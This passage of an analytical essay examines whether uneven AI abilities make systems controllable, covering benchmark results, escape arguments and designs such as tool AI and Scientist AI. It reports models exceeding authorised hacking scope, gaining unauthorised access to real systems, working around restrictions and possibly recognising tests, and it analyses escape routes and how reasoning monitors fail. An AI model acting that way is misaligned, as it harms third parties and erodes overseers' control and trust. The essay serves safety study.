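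The Riemann proof was also one of several successes. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof, Understanding AI reports.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

Four days later, Kelly and colleagues published Humanity's First Exam, the test of easy questions with the steaming coffee mugs. They collected social media posts showing silly mistakes by new models and used them to list basic abilities, such as counting objects, naming colours and following a rule exactly. They then wrote new questions for each ability. Each question had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise, and embarrassing if a model got it wrong.

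The finished exam has 136 families of four questions. Each family consists of an original question and three variations with different wording, objects or layout but the same logic. A model attempts each question four times and passes the family only if all 16 answers are correct. The models had no web search and could not write code. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%.

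People also make mistakes on these questions. Four human raters tried each original question, and the researchers kept it only if at least three of them got it right. The raters still averaged 90.8%. On single answers, GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore roughly superhuman at an exam designed to expose weaknesses in models like it. Consistency is harder to compare. If the raters' mistakes were random, a typical rater would get 16 answers in a row right only about a fifth of the time. Human mistakes probably cluster on particular questions, so the true figure should be higher, but a fair comparison would need people to answer every variation four times too.

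The models' mistakes cluster. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 2.2% chance of error on every question, it would pass only about 70% of families (0.978^16). It passed 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families, which is useful to anyone who can identify them. But the top five models also solved every family when they needed only one success in several tries. They can answer the hard questions, but not reliably, so a single successful test on such a question would give false reassurance.

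Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Mistakes about position, direction or the path of a line made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%, according to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. The 73% partly reflects the make-up of the exam, because 316 of the 544 questions include a picture. But models also went wrong about twice as often on questions with pictures as on questions with text alone. Letting them reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

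The measured gap between models and people can depend heavily on the test, as counting shows. The best model on *HumanSightBench* got only 27.5% of the counting questions right, and no model correctly answered any of the hardest 61.8%. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the counting questions in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, though still worse than people. A buyer's view of whether a model could count stock on a shelf would depend heavily on which test they had seen.

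### Why an average hides the floor

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average z-score of 0.49 would put it above the typical person, even though it scored in roughly the bottom 16% of people on visual puzzles. Its high mathematics score offsets its low puzzle score in the average, but skill at mathematics doesn't help someone who needs a model for a visual task.

An overall score also doesn't show which tasks a model will fail. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, illustrate this with the high jump. We can predict that an athlete who can clear two metres will fail at three. We can't predict much from knowing only that they cleared 85% of their attempts, because we don't know how high the bar was. They argue that a weaker system with predictable failures is easier to use than a stronger one that fails unpredictably. With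 predictable failures, an employer can send the difficult cases to a person. Otherwise, a person has to check everything, which uses up much of the time the system saves.

They instead measure 18 basic abilities separately, including working memory and the ability to understand what other people are thinking. An AI system rates how much of each ability a test question demands, from 0 to 5, and the researchers then look for the level at which a model starts to fail. To match models to jobs, they also asked 410 employees in six fields which abilities mattered most in their work. Across the six AI systems they profiled, ability levels varied more within each system than between systems. If that holds more widely, an employer often can't fix a model's weakness by switching to another company's model.

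However, the matching step brings back the problem of averages. The employees rated how important each ability was, not the minimum level the job required. A model can therefore get a high suitability score for a job while lacking an essential ability. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't test for this, and recommend using them to choose what to pilot, not to decide what to automate.

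Long tasks expose a model's weakest abilities because one bad step can spoil the rest. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will fail more than half of all 23-step tasks unless it notices and corrects its mistakes. ShellBench tests agents on everyday jobs involving emails, calendars and receipts, and runs each job three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks* reports that the best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the jobs.

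Models' rankings on ShellBench also changed with the software that connected them to their tools. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one setup and lost to it in another. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in the first setup and 38.1% in the second. Morris and colleagues anticipated this difficulty when they distinguished the unevenness of a model from that of the whole system around it. Most scores in this field describe only the model, although people who use AI at work depend on the whole system.

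Some weaknesses may not show up in any set of tests. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in Humanity's First Exam, but thezvi complains in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems and then struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he reports that most feedback on the model has been negative. The exam probably wouldn't reveal such a weakness, because its questions are short and have clear right answers.

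## Controllable in what sense, and do weaknesses help?

Gaps in an AI system's abilities make it less useful, but they might also make it easier to control. A model that can't reliably finish an office task three times in a row seems unlikely to outwit the people who run it. Whether this is reassuring depends on what keeps a system under control.

### Inability, disposition and confinement

A system may stay under control because it is unable to resist. AlphaGo can't stop anyone from switching it off, since it can only choose moves in Go. A system may also be disposed to accept correction, so that it stops when told to even if it could carry on. Developers try to train this disposition into language models, and they call a model misaligned when it tends to act against their intentions. Finally, a system's surroundings may confine it. A model on a computer with no network connection can't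 send an email, however capable or misaligned it is.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, can now break through strong computer security. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes expert tests in which the model used previously unknown flaws to run code of its choice in well-defended browsers. But in a test of its disposition, Astra never went beyond the target it had permission to attack, even when OpenAI gave it hacking tasks that were difficult or impossible. OpenAI also confines the released version with software that checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops any that look unauthorised.

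Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in the same test, so its disposition didn't reliably keep it within its limits. The controls around it still worked, because the test used a decoy and nothing in the results suggests that Sol could have stopped OpenAI from shutting it down.

Confinement failed in a set of security tests that an outside partner built for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In four runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of runs in which Claude could have gone online, then widened the search to about 481 million records, and found no other incident as serious.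 So in the great majority of runs where the boundary may have been open, Claude's disposition or its limited ability was enough to prevent an incident that serious.

People disagree about whether disposition also failed in the four runs. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin says Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that claim. Anthropic's original explanation has some merit, since a model that believes it is in a simulation is doing what its testers asked when it attacks the systems it finds.

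It is harder to blame a setup mistake for what happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of a hacking exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and Anthropic's safeguards for general-release models were off. With so little confinement, safety depended heavily on the model's disposition, which failed in about a fifth of the runs.

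The protections also affect one another. Confinement consists largely of software, so a system that is very good at finding software flaws is harder to confine.

### The argument from weakness

The hope that uneven AI will be safe AI rests mainly on inability. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Escaping human control takes several abilities together, such as long-range planning, concealment and gaining resources.
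2. The system is worse than people at one or more of these.
3. No person, tool or other AI system supplies what it lacks.
4. Tests reveal what it lacks.
5. It goes on lacking it.

If all five are true, the system can't escape, and the people responsible for it can know that it can't.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a loss of control is arguably less likely with a very uneven system than with one whose abilities are even. A very uneven system may lack the breadth to carry out a complex plan across several fields, so it would depend on people to fill its gaps, and that dependence would probably bring extra oversight. They don't claim to have shown this, and they call for research into how measures of unevenness relate to real risks.

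The argument that weak planning keeps a system controllable has a small logical gap, apart from any question of evidence. A system could plan worse than people and still plan well enough to escape. The argument works only if the system's planning falls below the level an escape requires, and nobody knows what that level is.

### How much does an escape take?

The premise that escape takes several abilities is most plausible for large plans. Morris and colleagues note that complex catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, usually require a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge rather than one narrow skill.

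When every part of a plan has to succeed, the weakest ability matters most. Suppose an escape takes five steps, and a system manages four of them 90% of the time but the fifth only 10% of the time. Its chance of completing all five is about 7%. If 50 copies tried independently, though, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 97%. The true figure would be much lower, because copies of one model would tend to fail in the same way and a failed attempt would alert people. Even so, a low success rate is a much weaker protection than a real inability, which no number of attempts can overcome.

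In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman focus on long-range planning. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading model, but they accept for the sake of argument that AI will one day far exceed people in many fields. They deny that this would be enough to win a long contest.

Barak and Edelman distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. A short-term goal, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, produces work that people can judge on its own. A long-term goal, such as making a company as valuable as possible over ten years, needs a strategy that nobody can judge with confidence until it has been carried out. AI's great advantage is that it can process a lot of information quickly, and Barak and Edelman argue that this helps less the further ahead one plans. They compare this to weather forecasting, where computer simulations easily beat simple rules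 for the next few days but lose their advantage over longer periods because the weather becomes too unpredictable. If business and politics work in the same way, a planner far more intelligent than its human rivals will gain little from that intelligence when planning far ahead.

They add that people facing such a planner would have short-term AI systems to do their engineering, analyse their options and secure their computers. The relevant contest is therefore between a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and a firm that AI runs entirely. For people to lose control, firms run entirely by AI would have to dominate those led by humans, and Barak and Edelman see little evidence that they would.

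They also expect long-range planning to be hard to train. If each step of a plan could lead to a dead end, successful attempts become too rare to learn from as plans get longer. With a 1% risk at each step, about 37% of attempts would complete 100 steps, but only about 0.004% would complete 1,000.

The evidence from human careers is weaker. On Swedish army tests of recruits, men who became doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, heads of large companies 0.85 and mayors 0.6. The company heads earned about three times as much as the doctors, so employers evidently valued something other than test scores. But all these men fall within the human range, so the figures can't show how much a planner far outside it would gain.

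Forecasting contests may be a better test. The ten best bots on Metaculus finished almost level with ten professional forecasters in summer 2026. We would expect this result if both were approaching the limit of what anyone can predict, but also if the bots were improving steadily and happened to be passing the human level that summer.

A sharper objection, from a reader's comment below Barak and Edelman's essay, is that an AI system needs only one long-range strategy that works, while the essay has to show that none would. A contest may also end long before the world becomes too unpredictable to plan for. Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people at hacking, and a break-in can be over in hours.

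Nintil also includes superior planning in the mix of abilities that can make a system dangerous even if it doesn't beat people at everything. Planning matters all the more because the essay rules out exotic technology, runaway self-improvement and persuasion better than the best human con artist's. The two essays conflict here, because if Barak and Edelman are right that superior planning brings little benefit, Nintil's mix loses its most important ability.

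Nintil also observes that the mix of abilities an escape requires depends on where the system is. A data centre in the Amazon jungle or in 17th-century London could do very little. A system can do much more in a society where customers can rent computers almost anonymously and people deal with one another through screens, because it can pass for a person. An escape therefore requires fewer abilities as people move more of their affairs online and give AI agents access to them.

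Recent events suggest that small escapes already require few abilities. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that in 2026 AI agents built by four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) broke into hundreds of computer systems belonging to American and Australian businesses and public bodies. Current models have many weaknesses, but these didn't prevent the breaches. Briefly getting past a particular limit takes much less ability than permanently evading human control, so the premise that weaknesses would prevent an escape is plausible only for a lasting one.

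### Are the gaps in the right places?

The best-documented gaps in current models are in seeing, counting and doing the same thing correctly every time. A system that miscounts coffee mugs could still be good at hiding a file. These gaps support the argument that weaknesses make a system controllable only if they extend to planning, concealment, gaining resources or another skill needed to escape.

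There is much less evidence about planning and concealment. The August 2026 estimates put the best models about level with skilled generalists at long tasks, though the models' repeated failures at everyday office jobs suggest their ability is lower. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's, partly because Astra had more control over what it wrote on simple tasks. Astra still appeared to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. This weakness makes it easier to monitor, but the weakness seems to be shrinking.

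Many gaps are also gaps in reliability, like those Humanity's First Exam found in the best models. If the models' gaps in planning are similar, they can sometimes complete planning tasks that they usually fail.

The best-informed support for the premise comes from a dispute over why the risk is low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assessed the chance that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe. It cited all three kinds of protection: the models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, severe misalignment unknown to the company was very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated the risk as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

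METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They therefore accepted the argument from weakness for models that existed in July 2026. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

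If weakness is the main reason for the low rating, the rating will need another justification as models improve. There are signs that this is already happening with the risk that models could dangerously speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later with much fuller access, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

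A gap in a system's abilities can also make it more dangerous. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay figure of Jewish legend that is immensely strong and follows orders too literally. Their example is a model with superhuman skill at coding or science but little awareness of context, which may pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. The argument from weakness treats each gap as a missing means of escape. A system without common sense is less able to plot, but it is also more likely to cause an accident, because common sense keeps capable workers from doing something stupid.

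Some small incidents fit this description. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. For example, it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far did minimal damage and were much less serious than the earlier break-ins. Claude could use the websites but, in at least some cases, misjudged what it should do there. In others it worked around a restriction, which looks more like a failure of disposition.

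Some experimental evidence suggests that weakness leads to accidents more than to plots. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, describes a paper in which Anthropic researchers gave models the same problems many times. They checked whether a model repeated the same mistake, as it would if it were pursuing a wrong goal, or made different ones. Mistakes varied more as tasks got harder, and the researchers predict a future with industrial accidents but less consistent pursuit of bad goals. This supports the argument from weakness, because a lasting escape would be a hard task that needs consistency over many steps. Kinne accepts the observations but objects that the method works only where there is a known right answer. It therefore can't measure behaviour in open-ended work, such as planning an escape.

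### Who supplies what is missing?

The premise that nobody and nothing fills the gap is the hardest to defend, because developers turn models into products by filling such gaps. For example, models can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so they forget details during long jobs. OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, therefore lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of its work. This partly makes up for the model's weak memory without changing its weights, so tests of the model alone would not show the improvement.

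Barak and Edelman acknowledge that a system with long-term goals might use short-term AI as components, so people wouldn't be the only ones with AI help.

People fill many of the remaining gaps. Whether this makes a system safer depends on how much those people understand and whether they would object. Cryptography, the mathematics of keeping data secret and proving who sent it, is a good example. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* announced that researchers using Claude had found better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

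*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack is a subtler speed-up. A formal proof can help confirm it, but human experts often have to check that the proof is about the right statement. A specialist system that needs this kind of help depends on people who understand its work. An agent whose user approves every request without reading it also depends on a person, but that approval doesn't protect anyone.

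### What can a failed test prove?

A model that passes a hacking test can hack, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have an ability that the test didn't bring out. The argument from weakness is therefore hard to support, because it depends on establishing a weakness, which is much harder than establishing a strength.

Anthropic lists several ways its own assessment could be wrong. It may underestimate its models' hidden abilities or how often they recognise tests. If they recognise tests more often than it believes, their behaviour in tests would be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere. Abilities might also change suddenly as models get larger. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version,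 they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Tests can also make a model look stronger than it is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, while Sol scored 78.5%. Because the models might have seen these flaws in training, OpenAI built a version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39% and Sol's to 5.5%. Overestimating a system's abilities is better than underestimating them when judging whether it is safe. But during the new test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws, an ability the test was not designed to measure.

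In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan reports Anthropic's warning to other developers that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval [evaluation] behind it". Scores can depend on small design choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice or what order the answers are in, and tests with a single question miss harm that builds up over a long conversation.

Even a complete record of what a model did may not be enough. When Anthropic first searched for break-ins by Claude, it missed a set of runs that had also had internet access. It found the fourth incident, which happened in January, only about seven months later, while gathering records to share with METR.

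Tests can identify some gaps in a system's abilities, but they can't show that a gap blocks every route to escape, because nobody knows all the routes. Even if tests could show this, the result would hold only until the system gained the missing ability.

### Harm without escape

The argument that weaknesses make a system controllable is about escape. A system can do great harm without escaping if people use its strongest abilities and supply everything else themselves. Cryptography is now the clearest example.

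Many encryption methods rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. For instance, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be impractical. Someone who found a fast way to recover them could read messages the senders believed were secret.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Unlike the July results, these weaknesses affect methods in use. The companies didn't name the methods or publish the attacks. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

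To contribute to such a discovery, a model needs to be very good at mathematics, even if it can't count mugs. It doesn't need to make long-range plans, hide its intentions or raise money, because an intelligence agency or a criminal group can do all of that. WPXI's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* reports that, according to the National Security Agency, America's adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A future attack could therefore expose messages sent years before.

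Nothing in the statement suggests that anyone lost control of the models. Researchers tested them, and Anthropic and OpenAI reported the results to the government and restricted access. The danger comes from the knowledge, which would remain dangerous even if both companies switched off their models. The companies also can't prevent others from finding it because, as they point out, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

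The case partly supports Barak and Edelman, who hoped that people with short-term AI could strengthen their defences before anyone attacked. The companies found these weaknesses early enough to warn the government, and now plan to replace their own cryptography by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. But American and British authorities had been aiming to complete the change by the start of 2031, so many organisations may be slower. The case also shows a limit of one defence that Barak and Edelman propose, software with a formal proof of security. Such proofs often assume that a particular mathematical problem is hard, and they offer no protection if that assumption is wrong.

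In ordinary hacking, the strongest published evidence again comes from Astra. When OpenAI ran it without the public version's safeguards, experts found that it could break into well-defended browsers and build attacks that gain extra privileges on well-defended operating systems. On ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into attacks, it succeeded 42.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for Sol. OpenAI gives no human scores for these tests, so they don't establish that Astra is superhuman at hacking. But the results were enough for OpenAI to decide that Astra had reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own safety framework. The public version refuses to create working attacks.

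Someone who wants to attack a hospital already has a motive and a target, and may lack only the skill. In these cases the attacker's lack of skill protected the public, and a model can supply that skill. OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies raised essentially this concern in an open letter in August. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that they warned organisations had only months to prepare, because AI is making sophisticated hacking cheaper and available to more people.

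How much harm a dangerous ability causes depends heavily on who can use it. Developers can try to remove the ability from a model, or keep it and restrict access. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist interviewed by Harvard Gazette, studied how AI might contribute to a terrorist attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. He thinks a developer who controls all access to a model can make it very secure, though not perfectly, by using every available safeguard. He expects a major attack to involve either a model whose developer didn't use all of those safeguards or one whose weights anyone can download.

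A developer can have safeguards and not use them. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web reports that over the next eleven months, the company ran 133 million chats with contractors while those filters were off.

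## Keeping systems narrow or passive on purpose

The weaknesses in today's models are mostly accidents. Nobody designed Claude to lose track of a rope, for example, and the next version may not. Some researchers have therefore proposed that developers deliberately limit systems, to get superhuman results without building a general superhuman agent. A system might only give advice, do only one kind of work, or never learn about certain subjects.

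Drug design is a useful test of these proposals. Suppose a company wants a new antibiotic that kills a certain bacterium without harming the patient. It could use any of three systems.

| System | What it does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow predictor | Learns from molecules that chemists have already tested, then estimates the chance that a new one will work | Which molecules to score, and which to make and test |
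| Question-answering system | Suggests molecules, explains how they might work, lists likely side effects and proposes experiments | What to ask, what to believe and which experiments to run |
| Agent | Chooses a molecule, orders a test from a laboratory, reads the result and chooses the next molecule | The goal, the budget, the kinds of test it may order and when to stop it |

With all three systems, doctors and regulators still decide whether to try the drug on patients, but they differ in how much the system can do before a person has to agree.

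### Advice without action

Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) makes the best-known case for an AI that advises and never acts. The institute, where Yudkowsky worked, wanted to learn how to give a superhuman agent goals that match human ones. Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. His reason was that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

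Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI. A tool and an agent both start by calculating the action A that would most increase some quantity P, given the data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool only displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it scores several routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. He argued that such a program has no reason to trick anyone, because it contains no instruction to bring about a result in the world.

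In the antibiotic search, P might be the chance of a cure and A the choice of a molecule to make. If the tool needs more data, it can recommend a test, and the chemists decide whether to run it. Karnofsky would let people drop particular reviews once the tool's requests had proved sound.

Yudkowsky replied within months that both steps are harder than they look. Google Maps can search a road network with standard methods, but nobody can check every possible molecule. To find better answers than people can, a system may have to invent new ways of searching. People needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any Rubik's cube in at most 20 moves. A tool that could do that kind of work would contain a powerful planner, even if it only produced a list.

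Displaying the answer is also difficult. If the system proposes a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, people may be unable to check whether it would work. Developers could reward explanations that people accept, but a persuasive wrong explanation would earn the reward too. Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of advice. Cars adjust their own fuel mix and trading programs place their own orders, because asking a person would take too long. He allowed that an advisory system might be the best design, but thought building one would take the same safety expertise as building an agent.

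Language models have since shown that each of them was partly right. Karnofsky was right that very general ability could arrive in systems that mostly answered questions. But his safety argument relies on programmers being able to leave out a separate "execute" step, and a language model has no such step. Text that a person would read as advice becomes an action when a program runs it as a command. The antibiotic company could turn its question-answering system into an agent by connecting it to a laboratory's ordering page.

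### Many specialists

Eric Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed to limit what a system knows. He assumed a hard case, in which AI can already improve AI quickly and nobody can read what it has learned. His method has four steps:

1. Use the AI to build a second system that can still learn well but contains as little information as possible. ("MDL" stands for minimum description length.) Facts take up space and people can teach them again later, so the small system should lose them. It should also lose any plans directed at the outside world, because those depend on many facts.
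2. Teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one subject, and control what it reads.
3. After each task, go back to a saved version, so that the system keeps nothing it picked up along the way.
4. Connect the specialists through fixed channels, and have one of them translate between the others and the human users.

For the antibiotic, one specialist system might learn chemistry and another might learn how the liver breaks down drugs. Neither would need any information about laboratories, money or hackers. People would choose the problem and decide what to do with the answer.

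It is hard to keep a system narrow because it can infer things nobody taught it. Drexler points out that no learner could guess the vocabulary of a language it has never encountered. But he admits that if a system has ordinary knowledge about the world, it may be extremely hard to judge how much more it could work out. He also warns that people could combine safe components into a risky whole.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, applied the idea to AI as a whole. He expected AI to grow as a collection of services, one of which would develop new services. Together they could do everything a general superintelligence could. Some would be agents, but with bounded tasks.

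One of Drexler's examples is medical research. Other writers had worried that a superintelligent agent with the goal of curing cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody would treat medical research as a single task. Some people invent techniques, others run trials, allocate money or check safety, and AI could help with each job separately. Developers could test each component by itself and use rival systems to look for flaws in a proposal. The law already requires people to oversee much of this work, so Drexler counts oversight as part of the job.

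He doesn't claim the result would be safe. He sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and a complete set of services would include building unsafe agents. He thought somebody would probably build them unless others prevented it, and he hoped people would by then have equally powerful services for advice and security.

Language models have weakened one of Drexler's arguments, that packing every ability into one agent would add complexity for little benefit. A single model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions, and a company may find it easier to buy that model than to assemble a dozen specialized ones.

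In a more recent case for specialists, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that specialists perform better. They start from the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best at every problem. A system does well by making assumptions that fit its task. Its computing power is also limited, so whatever it uses on unrelated tasks is unavailable for the main one, and training on several tasks can make them interfere with one another. They doubt that a system that also folded laundry could match AlphaFold, which succeeded by concentrating on proteins.

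Goldfeder and colleagues add that people are specialists too. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he is bad at chess compared with a good chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that a human brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

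The theorem is not enough to support their argument, because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern, whereas real tasks often share structure. A model that has learned physics may well be better at chemistry as a result, and they accept that training on related tasks can help. They also expect models that generate one token at a time to be brittle over long tasks, because small errors accumulate. Those errors matter much less when software can catch them along the way, as a proof checker does in mathematics.

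This argument is about performance, and it gives little reassurance about safety. Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that can quickly learn to beat people at any human task and to do useful tasks people can't do at all. They would measure progress by how fast a system learns new skills. Such a system might give the company an excellent antibiotic predictor, but its gaps would last only until it had a reason to fill them, whereas Drexler's specialists were meant to keep theirs.

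### Where three properties meet

Aguirre would restrict the combination of autonomy (independence of action), generality (the range of tasks a system can handle) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks the great danger lies in systems that have a high level of all three.

*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human*, gives examples of AI systems with only one of three properties: autonomy, generality, and high capability. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and need careful management. Aguirre would keep developers from combining all three, mainly through limits on computing power and strict legal liability for harm.

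The antibiotic predictor has only intelligence. The question-answering system has intelligence and generality. The agent's classification depends on how it is built. If it can only pick molecules from a catalogue and order one kind of test, it has little generality. If the company builds it on a leading language model and gives it email and a budget, it is close to having all three. The two versions might do the same job, but the second could do many other things, so it makes sense to treat them differently.

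For systems that act by themselves, the chapter calls for guarantees like those in other safety-critical industries, with a figure for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Such proofs are practical today for short programs and simple properties, and the chapter expresses the hope that AI will extend them. That hope looks more realistic now that AI can produce enormous formal proofs, but people still have to state the right property. The company could perhaps prove that its agent never exceeds its budget, but it would struggle even to state formally that the agent never orders anything harmful.

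Uneven ability makes the scheme harder to apply. A system has the forbidden combination in its full form if it matches or exceeds the best people on all three properties. GPT-6 Astra handles many kinds of task, works as an agent and can break into well-defended browsers, but it counts objects less accurately than people. To classify such a system, a regulator would have to decide which abilities count as intelligence.

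A system can also be dangerous with only one of the properties. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a drug-design program that normally avoided toxic molecules. When the researchers rewarded toxicity instead, the program proposed 40,000 molecules in less than six hours, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of the molecules. The program was narrow and had no goals of its own, and the danger came from what a person could ask it to design. Aguirre's chapter recognises this kind of risk and recommends strong restrictions on which systems developers may release for anyone to modify.

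### A scientist that only estimates

A group led by Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, divides agency differently in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to act in the world, and goals. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have very limited means to act and no goals.

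It has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, and gives each a probability. An inference machine then uses the theories to estimate how likely a given answer is. For a question *X* and a possible answer *Y*, it should calculate

P(Y | X) = Σ P(T) × P(Y | X, T)

where the sum runs over all the theories *T*, and P(T) is the probability of each theory given the data.

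Suppose a molecule kills the bacterium and there are two theories about why. The first, with a probability of 70%, is that it blocks a protein found only in bacteria. If that is right, the chance of harm to patients is 5%. The second, with a probability of 30%, is that it damages cells of every kind, which would put the chance of harm at 60%. The overall estimate of the chance of harm is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 21.5%. A system that adopted the likelier theory would report 5%, and the company might go ahead with a dangerous trial. The same calculation helps to design experiments, because the most useful test is one for which the theories predict different results, and people then decide whether to run it.

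Bengio and colleagues also want the system to separate what is true from what people say. A language model that learns from a misleading paper may repeat its claims. A Scientist AI would treat the paper as evidence that somebody made those claims, and separately estimate whether the claims are true. Predictions can also influence events. For example, a forecast that a drug will fail can scare off its investors. To avoid this, users can ask about an imagined world in which the AI has no effect on anything.

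The system could also act as a guardrail for other AI. Before the antibiotic agent could order a test, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of various harms and block the order if the risk was too high. People would have to decide how much risk to accept.

Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power, because each question has a single correct probability and more computation brings the system closer to it. An agent with a badly specified goal, by contrast, may use extra computation to exploit the flaw. In practice, any network would only approximate the right probabilities, and the errors might be worst in unfamiliar situations, where people most need a warning. The design also guards only against the system having goals of its own. A user could easily build an agent around it by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve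 a goal and carrying out the answer.

Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to pursue the plan. The short-term version adapts an existing model to work as a guardrail, and the long-term version trains a new kind of system from scratch. The long-term version is still a research programme, and nobody has shown that it can match the leading language models.

### Do tools turn into agents?

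*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, argues that people will not stick to tools even if tools are safer. The argument has five premises:

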